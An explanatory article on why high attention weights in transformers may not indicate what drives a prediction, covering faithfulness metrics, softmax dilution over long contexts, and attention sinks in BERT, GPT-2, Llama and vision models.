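# Why a high attention weight in a transformer may not mark what matters

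## What is an attention weight, and when would it explain a prediction?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. The mixing step is called attention. For every position, the network computes a set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes to the mix.

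Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, and people often read the plots as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues briefly mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit of attention, and researchers have disputed this in print since 2019. If a model labels a film review negative and the plot shows a large weight on "dull", a reader might conclude that the model relied on "dull". Whether that is true depends on what the model does with the weight after computing it.

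### How a head computes its weights

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, Google's language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing". The transformer looks up a learned vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (a small network that works on one position at a time), and each part adds its result to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running representation the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at each position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it.

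The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate learned matrices. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then combines them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

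Here $i$ is the position that the head is updating, $j$ is a position it may draw on, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key (64 in the original transformer). The attention score $s_{ij}$ can take any value. The middle formula, softmax, turns the scores for one query into attention weights $a_{ij}$, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The head multiplies $o_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$. Papers usually write these formulas for the whole sequence at once, as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, with the queries, keys and value vectors stacked into matrices.

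Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 coordinates a typical score without the division would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make softmax's gradients tiny and hamper learning.

The formula for an attention weight does not include the value vector. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. A weight of 0.67 may therefore multiply a long vector or one close to zero. Within one head in one layer, a weight does have a clear meaning, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) say in *What Does BERT Look At?*. It is how heavily a word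 counts in the next representation of the current word. The prediction also depends on the other heads, the sum already in the residual stream and all the later layers. Even Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), who build explanation methods from attention weights in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that the weights do not directly determine the output.

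Models that generate text from left to right, such as OpenAI's GPT series, need a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and softmax turns that into a weight of exactly 0. The first token therefore always gives itself a weight of 1, whatever that token is. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

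Without a mask, the formulas above ignore word order, so shuffling the sentence doesn't change the score between any pair of words. A positional encoding supplies this information. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector before the first layer. The most common method now, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position embedding, which rotates successive pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, and the positions affect the score only through the distance between the two tokens. With either method, position affects the score, so part of any attention weight may reflect the token's position.

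Some tokens are not words. BERT's input starts with a classification token (labeled CLS in most plots) and has a separator (SEP) after each text. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that classifiers built on BERT typically use only the final vector of the classification token. People who want to explain a classification therefore tend to look at that token's weights. Many text-generating models put a beginning-of-sequence marker before the text. Tokens like these often become attention sinks, which receive very large weights from many queries largely regardless of content.

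### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map is an $n \times n$ table of one head's weights for one input, with a row for each query token and a column for each token it can attend to. Plotting software shows the table as a heatmap or draws lines of varying thickness between the words. BertViz, the tool presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), draws lines for a layer and head that the user picks. The map depends heavily on that choice. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), for example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 attends mostly to the previous token, so a large weight in its map gives little information about the word it falls on.

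Researchers may process attention weights before plotting them. Clark and colleagues wanted maps between words, but BERT had split about 8% of the words in their data into pieces. For each split word, they added up the weights to its pieces and averaged the weights from its pieces, which keeps each row's total at 1.

Averaging the 144 maps for a sentence loses a lot of information, because heads specialise. Clark and colleagues treated the word with the largest weight as each head's prediction of a grammatical relation. Head 10 in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best rule of the form "always pick the word two places to the left". Head 11 in the same layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. No single head did well across all relations. If one of these heads puts 0.9 on a word to which the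 other heads give almost no weight, the word averages about 0.075 over the layer and 0.006 over the whole model. A separator that every head gives 0.3 will dominate the averaged map. The average also counts all heads equally, although some write far more into the residual stream than others.

### Why a deep-layer position no longer stands for its word

An attention map labels each position with its input word, which is reasonable in the first layer. After that layer, the vector at "dull" also contains information from other positions, and the second layer mixes these combined vectors again. By layer 8, a weight on "dull" applies to whatever information has accumulated at that position.

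Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information between positions. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive the vector at each position is to each input token, and scaled the results to sum to 1. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. By the last layer, another token had the largest influence at 30% of positions. A learned linear map could still recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The token label on an attention map therefore identifies the position correctly, but most of the influence on the vector there comes from elsewhere in the sentence.

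Mixing becomes visible when attention weights are compared with the effect of removing words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the tokens by this change and by the classification token's attention weights, averaged over heads. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 in layer 1, between 0.10 and −0.11 in layers 2 to 4, and 0.29 in layer 6. It also varied widely between sentences, so for some of them even the first layer's weights were a poor indicator of which tokens affected the prediction.

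Their repair, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents what the residual stream carries over unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. That raised the layer-6 correlation to 0.71. On a pretrained model tuned for sentiment, however, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13 for both raw weights and rollout. Rollout still averages over heads and ignores the value vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it also gives the same result whichever class the model favours.

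Larger models show a related pattern. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering the vector at a month named in the prompt had an effect mainly in the early layers, while altering the last token's vector had an effect mainly in roughly the final third of layers. A high attention weight on the month's position in a late layer would therefore be weak evidence that the model was using the month at that point.

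### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. People often confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing highlighted words with those that human annotators marked doesn't measure faithfulness either, because annotators mark the words that should decide the prediction, which may not be the words the model used.

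A heatmap's usefulness doesn't prove that it reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the maps that highlight content words and make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Testing a map requires changing a weight, a vector or an input token and measuring the effect on the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two measures of this kind. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest.

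$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a high value favours the explanation. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when only those tokens are kept, so a low value is better. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its prediction, 35% confident without the highlighted words, and 85% confident with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05, so the highlighted words do well on both measures. Because attention weights rank tokens without a natural cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

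Their results show that one method can be more plausible than another but less faithful. They compared attention weights with simple gradients and with LIME, a method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the responses. Attention agreed best with human highlights on five of seven datasets, but it was less comprehensive than both other methods on all seven. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and LIME scored 0.280, but attention scored only 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.187. The weights came from a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so the figures do not transfer directly to the heads inside a transformer.

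These measures also have weaknesses. A sentence with words deleted is unlike the training data, which may account for some of the drop in confidence. Redundancy can also hide importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that if two components do the same job, removing either changes little and removing both changes a lot. The same applies to "superb" and "wonderful" in one review. The scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports raising the comprehensiveness of attention on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite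 orders. A small drop after one deletion is therefore only weak evidence that a token did nothing. The evidence is stronger if deleting the token together with likely substitutes also changes little.

### Two ways a high weight can mislead

Sometimes a token gets a high weight but barely affects the output. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier reads "The plot is dull." and gives "negative" a probability of 0.96. In one head's map, the classification token puts 0.85 of its weight on the full stop. Deleting the full stop lowers the probability to 0.95, while deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.40, so the map is an unfaithful account of the prediction. This pattern is common. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, and their gradient measurements suggest that changing those weights would hardly alter the output.

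In other cases the token does affect the output but is irrelevant to the task. Suppose that most training reviews mentioning Paris happened to be favourable. Given "Set in Paris, the film is dull", the classifier puts a large weight on "Paris" and predicts "positive". Deleting "Paris" flips the prediction. The attention map is faithful, but the model has learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself.

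A removal test shows that the full stop matters little, since deleting it lowers the prediction by only 0.01. The test gives "Paris" a high score, correctly, because "Paris" did drive the prediction. Recognizing that the model shouldn't rely on "Paris" takes knowledge of the task, or test sentences in which Paris and praise no longer go together. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a developer trying to correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one would lead them to fix the wrong thing. A developer who judged maps by plausibility and dismissed the "Paris" map for looking silly would be throwing away the correct diagnosis.

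## How can softmax give a large weight when nothing is relevant?

Suppose an attention head scores four tokens against a query at −5, −9, −9 and −9. If a high score indicates a good match, none of these tokens matches well. Softmax still gives the first token a weight of 0.948 and each of the others 0.017, because the weights must add up to 1 and the first token's score is the highest of the four.

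### Only differences between scores count

Dividing one token's weight by another's cancels the denominator in the softmax formula and leaves only the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

Adding the same number to every score therefore changes nothing. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 also give the first token a weight of 0.948, although it now looks like a good match. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts softmax with a variant that has a null option, which can take weight without adding anything to the output. The usual way to create this option is to add 1 to softmax's denominator. The first token's weight would then be 0.93 for scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, but only 0.007 for −5, −9, −9 and −9.

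Looking at the raw scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Adding the same vector to every key before taking the dot products would shift all of a query's scores equally and leave the head's output unchanged. Training therefore doesn't set any particular score as the boundary between a good match and a bad one, so a score of −5 may not mean a poor match.

The exponential also turns modest gaps in score into large gaps in weight. A gap of 1 makes one weight 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 4 makes it 55 times as large. Suppose "dull" and "tedious" are equally relevant to a classification, but the head gives them scores of 6 and 2 because of their positions in the sentence. If these are the only two tokens, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and someone reading the attention map would wrongly conclude that "tedious" was irrelevant.

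Irrelevant variation produces a gap of 4 more often when the scores have a larger scale. With random queries and keys of 64 coordinates, two scores differ by 4 or more about 0.5% of the time if the head divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and about 72% of the time if it doesn't. Training can undo the effect of the division by enlarging the query and key matrices. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the sizes of these matrices and the lengths of the token vectors limit a head's score spread, the gap between its highest and lowest scores, and therefore how sharp its attention can be.

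Scaling the scores changes the weights even when the ranking stays the same. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.87, although doubling adds no information about which token matters. *SSA* (2025) describes how this can be harmful in models that infer a rule from examples in the prompt. When the input contains large numbers, which are represented by long vectors, attention can put almost all its weight on one token, whether or not that token is relevant.

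### How a longer context dilutes the same gap

The weight also depends on the number of competing tokens. In the opening example, the first token's score is 4 higher than those of the other three. With the same lead over 99 tokens, its weight would be 0.36, over 999 tokens 0.05, and over 9,999 tokens 0.005. A token in a long document may therefore have a small weight even when its score is much higher than all the others.

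Veličković and colleagues prove that this dilution is unavoidable when scores are bounded. If a head attends to $n$ tokens and its score spread never exceeds $\delta$, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta} \;\le\; a_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}$$

so all the weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They then show that a transformer with a finite vocabulary does have bounded scores. It starts from a finite set of token vectors, and its layers are continuous functions and weighted averages, which keep the vectors within a fixed region however long the sequence gets. In any such model whose heads attend to the whole sequence, every weight eventually falls below any threshold.

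At ordinary context lengths, dilution affects some heads severely and others hardly at all. For a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the same researchers measured score spreads between 2.3 and 14.8 in the heads of Google's Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.7. With 4,000 tokens, a head with the average spread can't give any one token more than about 7% of its attention. A head with a spread of 14.8 can still give one token over 99%, and the upper bound doesn't start to constrain it until the context exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

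To see how dilution affects accuracy, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and report one of its features. Accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Dividing all the scores by a number below 1, known as lowering the temperature, makes the weights sharper. A version that adjusted the temperature to each input raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%. Sharper weights can't help much when the wrong item has the highest score, which happened more often in large sets.

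Random variation alone would produce this pattern. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the scores of irrelevant tokens as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ draws grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $\sigma = 1$, it averages 2.5 for 100 irrelevant tokens and 3.9 for 10,000. A relevant token with a score of 3 would outscore all 100 about 87% of the time, but almost never all 10,000. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, lowering the temperature would concentrate the weight on one of them.

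Ghaffari's team acknowledge that scores in a real model are neither independent nor exactly normal. Their results on OpenAI's GPT-4o fit the theory only loosely. The model's accuracy at finding a fact among similar decoys fell from 100% with 100 surrounding sentences to 80% with 300, then stayed at 80% up to 1,000. The team ran only 10 trials at each length and couldn't observe the attention scores.

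*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to identify which document in its context answers a query, then split the attention output of layer 19 into the part from the right document and the part from the others. With 500 documents, the right document's part was 0.91 times as long as the whole output vector. The ratio fell to 0.19 with 2,500 documents and 0.01 with 10,000. The whole vector became only 36% shorter, so the layer still added a sizeable update, almost all of it from irrelevant documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer still gave the right document its highest score for 33% of queries, but softmax spread the weight over so many documents that the right one received little of it.

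A common remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the context's size, so that the gaps between scores widen as the context grows. In the same study, this raised the share of correct answers at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document still received only 1.9% of layer 19's attention.

Attention can be concentrated on the wrong text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured the entropy of attention weights, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and highest when every token has an equal share. They compared two designs that restrict each query to a fixed number of blocks of text, both trained on contexts of 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, entropy had changed by only 0.22 in one and 0.15 in the other. Yet the first found a planted fact in only 25% of tests, down from 89% at the training length,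 while the second found it every time. The first design had become much worse at ranking the block containing the fact above the others, so its attention was still concentrated, but often on the wrong block.

### A task that requires a sink

A head often has nothing useful to add at a given position, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks. The head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream, which is called a no-op, in two ways. It can spread its weight over tokens whose value vectors cancel out, or it can put nearly all its weight on a sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports training a single attention layer on a task that required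 it to suppress its output under certain conditions. In every run tested, the layer formed a sink instead of using cancellation.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need a sink to solve one simple task. Each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker. One later token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of each token's vector record whether it is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining coordinates hold random content (zeros for the marker). At the trigger, the model must output the average of tokens 2 to $j$, so if the trigger is the fourth token, it must average tokens 2, 3 and 4. At every other position it must output the zero vector. The task imitates the behavior of attention heads that other researchers had found in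 language models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker.

Theorem 1 covers a model with a single softmax attention layer. Let $\eta$ be the model's largest error over all possible inputs and positions. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if $\eta$ is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every non-trigger position gives the marker a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The theorem holds however the model was trained.

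The proof is by contradiction. With $V = W_O W_V$, a token $z$ adds its attention weight times $Vz$ to the output. The marker comes first, attends only to itself and must produce zero, so $V$ maps it to a vector no longer than $\eta$. Even a large weight on the marker therefore adds very little to the output.

Suppose an ordinary token $z$ attends to itself with weight at least $\gamma$ at some non-trigger position. Removing other tokens can only raise that weight, so consider the sequence containing only the marker and $z$. The output at $z$ must be within $\eta$ of zero, and the marker contributes at most $\eta$. Since there are no other tokens, $z$ contributes at most $2\eta$. Hence $Vz$ has length at most $2\eta/\gamma$. If a different token attends to $z$, a similar argument with three tokens gives a bound of $4\eta/\gamma$. As the error shrinks, $Vz$ must therefore approach zero.

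But the head needs the content of $z$ when the trigger arrives. In the sequence of marker, $z$ and trigger $t$, the correct output at the trigger is $(z+t)/2$. If we replace $z$ with another crushed token $z'$ that differs from it in one content coordinate, the correct output changes by half the difference between them. But $Vz$ and $Vz'$ are both close to zero, so the model's output can change noticeably only along the direction $Vt$. With at least two content coordinates, we can always choose one that doesn't lie along that direction, so the model makes a large error. This contradicts the assumption that $\eta$ is small.

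The argument needs one more step for positions after the trigger, since they could attend to the trigger instead of the marker. When the trigger is the second token, the model has to reproduce it, so $Vt$ cannot be short. A later position that gave the trigger much weight would then fail to output zero. Ran-Milo shows that this weight can be at most about $4\eta$, so the rest must again go to the marker.

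The argument works for any form of attention whose weights add up to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight, so it doesn't depend on softmax's exponential. Theorem 3 shows that ReLU attention, which has no minimum total weight, can solve the task perfectly without a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with 0 and, in this version, divides the result by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker. Ran-Milo sets the query and key matrices so that the score is 1 when the trigger attends to itself or to an ordinary token, and 0 in all other cases. A trigger in position 4 then gives tokens 2, 3 and 4 a weight of 1/3 each. Every other position gives all tokens a weight of 0 and outputs exactly zero, as the task requires.

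Theorem 2 extends the result to several softmax layers, but it is much weaker. It guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one non-trigger position after the first gives the marker a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in at least one layer. It doesn't identify the layer or the position. It also covers only stacked attention layers, without the residual connections and feed-forward layers of a real transformer.

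Ran-Milo also trained models on the task, using 16-token sequences. In 1,000 test examples with the trigger in position 8, a one-layer softmax model gave the marker a weight close to 1 from every non-trigger position, and this weight barely varied between examples. A ReLU model was about as accurate but gave the marker almost no weight. The deeper models did have residual connections. All four heads formed strong sinks in a model with two layers of two heads, but at least one head gave the marker almost no weight in a model with four layers of four heads.

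These experiments partly make up for a limitation of the theorems, which only apply to models with extremely small worst-case errors. The theorems would not cover a model that failed badly on one input in a million, whereas developers train language models to reduce their average error. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing a weight of 0.95 on sequences of 16 tokens would require an error more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.01 at which Ran-Milo stopped training. The sinks therefore appeared while the error was still far too large for the theorem to guarantee them. However, the task was synthetic and its target was exactly zero. A head in a language model may not need to reach zero, since later layers can compensate for a small unwanted update.

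The proof relies on very short sequences, so it also assumes that any two tokens that can occur together can occur in positions 2 and 3. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) call this a strong assumption and prove a more general result that doesn't need it. One of their alternative conditions is that all the token vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, because positive weights can't then make them cancel. They found that this condition held in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, which makes it more plausible that sinks in real models serve the same purpose.

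They also point out that a head can stop mixing information between tokens without a sink if each token attends to itself. In 6% of GPT-2 medium's heads and 9.5% of Gemma 7B's, at least 40% of the attention went from tokens to themselves. Such a head may still change a token's vector, but its large weights don't indicate which other tokens mattered.

### What a weight of 0.95 means

A weight of 0.95 means that the exponential of the token's score is 19 times the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) derives the smallest score spread that can produce a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ among $n$ tokens:

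$$\log\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

A weight of 0.95 requires a spread between the highest and lowest scores of at least 2.9 with two tokens, 4.0 with four and 11.2 with 4,000. In a very short text, an incidental difference such as position could be enough. With 4,000 tokens, the spread has to be about twice the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, so the head has probably learned to single out that token.

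An attention head may have learned to give a token a large weight because the token is informative, or because it is a safe place to put weight when the head has nothing to add. The weight alone doesn't show which is true. In Ran-Milo's one-layer softmax model, the weights close to 1 all fell on the marker, at positions where the correct output was zero.

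## Why do first tokens, separators and punctuation draw so much attention?

In Ran-Milo's experiments, the sink formed on a marker that had no content. Developers of ordinary language and image models don't usually supply a token to serve as a sink, but sinks form during training anyway. In text, they tend to form on separators, full stops, very common words and whatever token comes first. In images, they tend to form on patches of plain background.

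### Where the large weights fall

Clark and colleagues described the pattern in BERT before the term "attention sink" existed. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators each. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together got more than half of the attention, compared with the 1/64, or about 1.6%, that they would get if BERT spread its attention evenly. Heads in the early layers favored the classification token instead, and heads in the deepest layers favored full stops and commas. All of these tokens are easy to find in any input. Every passage contains the classification token and the separator, and BERT's training never hides either one. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

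Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator serves as a no-op for BERT's heads when their function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs attends mostly to the separator from words that aren't nouns, and so can't be objects. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, because it would then have to attend widely, and over 90% of the attention from separators goes to separators.

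In models that generate text, the token that draws the most attention is the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to make models process endless text. To save memory, a program can store the key and value vectors of only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B ran this way with a window of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. Storing the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it mattered little which ones.

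Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that 93.7% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token an average weight above 0.3. The effect is mostly confined to the first token. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil compared the first token with the next few in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five kinds of text, and found that the first drew far more attention every time.

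Image models have sinks too. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in several such models, isolated patches drew high attention, often on plain background. These patches had unusually long vectors. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, most patch vectors at the output were shorter than 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. The patches with long vectors closely resembled their neighbors, so the model could discard what they showed without losing much.

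Darcet and colleagues then tested what the long vectors contained. A simple classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. However, the long vectors contained much more information about the image as a whole. From a single patch's vector, a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy if the vector was long and 17.1% if it was ordinary. The model seems to reuse redundant patches to store information, though it is less certain what that information is. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates these patches more with structure and texture than with high-level visual concepts.

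Some large weights in language models also fall on ordinary words in the middle of a text. In *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-2-7B on 232 texts that filled its 4,096-token context. They called a token an "attention attractor" if it received at least 0.03% of the attention from later tokens, a low threshold given that an equal share would be about 0.024%. In the shallow layers, the most frequent attractors included "the" and line breaks. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the apostrophe was the most frequent. In Llama-3-8B, "didn" and "don", which usually come just before an apostrophe, were among the most frequent.

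Wang and colleagues argue that these words help the model. Attractors attend to more distant tokens than other words do, and gradient measurements suggest that they pass on the information they gather. To test this, the researchers pruned the model's stored context, keeping only the first four tokens and any that were among the 256 most common in English web text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 89.4 on a trivia benchmark, compared with 90.3 with the full context. Its score on finding a particular passage fell from 71.0 to 27.9, and its score on classifying questions fell from 73.5 to 5.0. The classification prompts contained worked examples with labels, which the pruning deleted. In some layers, over 40% of these label tokens were attractors, so large weights there fell on tokens that the task required.

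For this reason, Su and colleagues call a token a sink only if it gets a high attention weight that doesn't match how much the token means or contributes. A label in a classification prompt is not a sink under this definition, and some of the common words may not be either, if they really do gather information. The first token in a language model usually is a sink, which is why most research on how sinks form has focused on it.

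### How training makes the first token a match for every query

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained language models under different conditions to see when sinks appear. Sinks emerged only after a model had trained effectively on enough data. They were weaker with small learning rates and stronger with weight decay, which pushes parameters toward zero. Changing the training data or the loss function could move the sink to another position. Models that had learned to form a sink formed one even on random tokens.

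An attention score depends on the length of the query, the length of the key and the angle between them. The researchers also found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than average, even though its vector in the residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens. Its score is high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

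Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a key bias, meaning that nearly every query matches its key but its value vector adds very little. This fits the perplexity results. Removing the first token takes away a large part of softmax's denominator, so the remaining weights all grow and the head adds a large update at positions where it would have added almost none. Putting a line break in the same position restores the denominator.

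Xiao and colleagues think the first token takes on this role because every later token can attend to it, whereas a token in the middle is hidden from the tokens before it. This explains why a sink at the start would be useful, but not how the model distinguishes the first token from the others, which depends on the architecture.

### How GPT-2 finds the first position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_j$ to the token at each position $j$. It also adds a learned constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query in a head. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to these two parts. With the query bias included, the dot product of a query and a key becomes

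$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) \;+\; b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) \;+\; c_i$$

Here $c_i$ contains the terms that involve GPT-2's key bias. They are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. The middle term depends on the key token but not on the query token. If this term is large for one key token, it raises that token's score for every query.

In GPT-2, the middle term is far larger for the first position than for any other. The feed-forward part of the first layer transforms $p_1$ into a vector with massive activations, which are coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. The key matrices in later layers map these coordinates onto the direction of the query bias. The query bias, the massive activations and the key matrices have adapted to one another during training.

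Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) while it processed 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
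| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for three massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

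A large weight on the first word in GPT-2 has little to do with what the word is, since deleting the word's own vector had almost no effect. Swapping the transformed position vectors almost eliminated the sink, leaving a weight of 0.035, about what the first position would get if every token divided its attention equally. However, removing the query bias still left a weight of 0.251, several times an equal share, so the query bias can't account for the whole sink.

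The GPT-2 explanation also doesn't apply to most current models. Many have no query bias, and those with rotary position embedding don't add a position vector to the first token, but these models still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits.

### The only token that isn't an average

The causal mask also distinguishes the first token from later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a single value vector. At later positions, the output is usually an average of several value vectors, and averaging cancels some of the differences between them.

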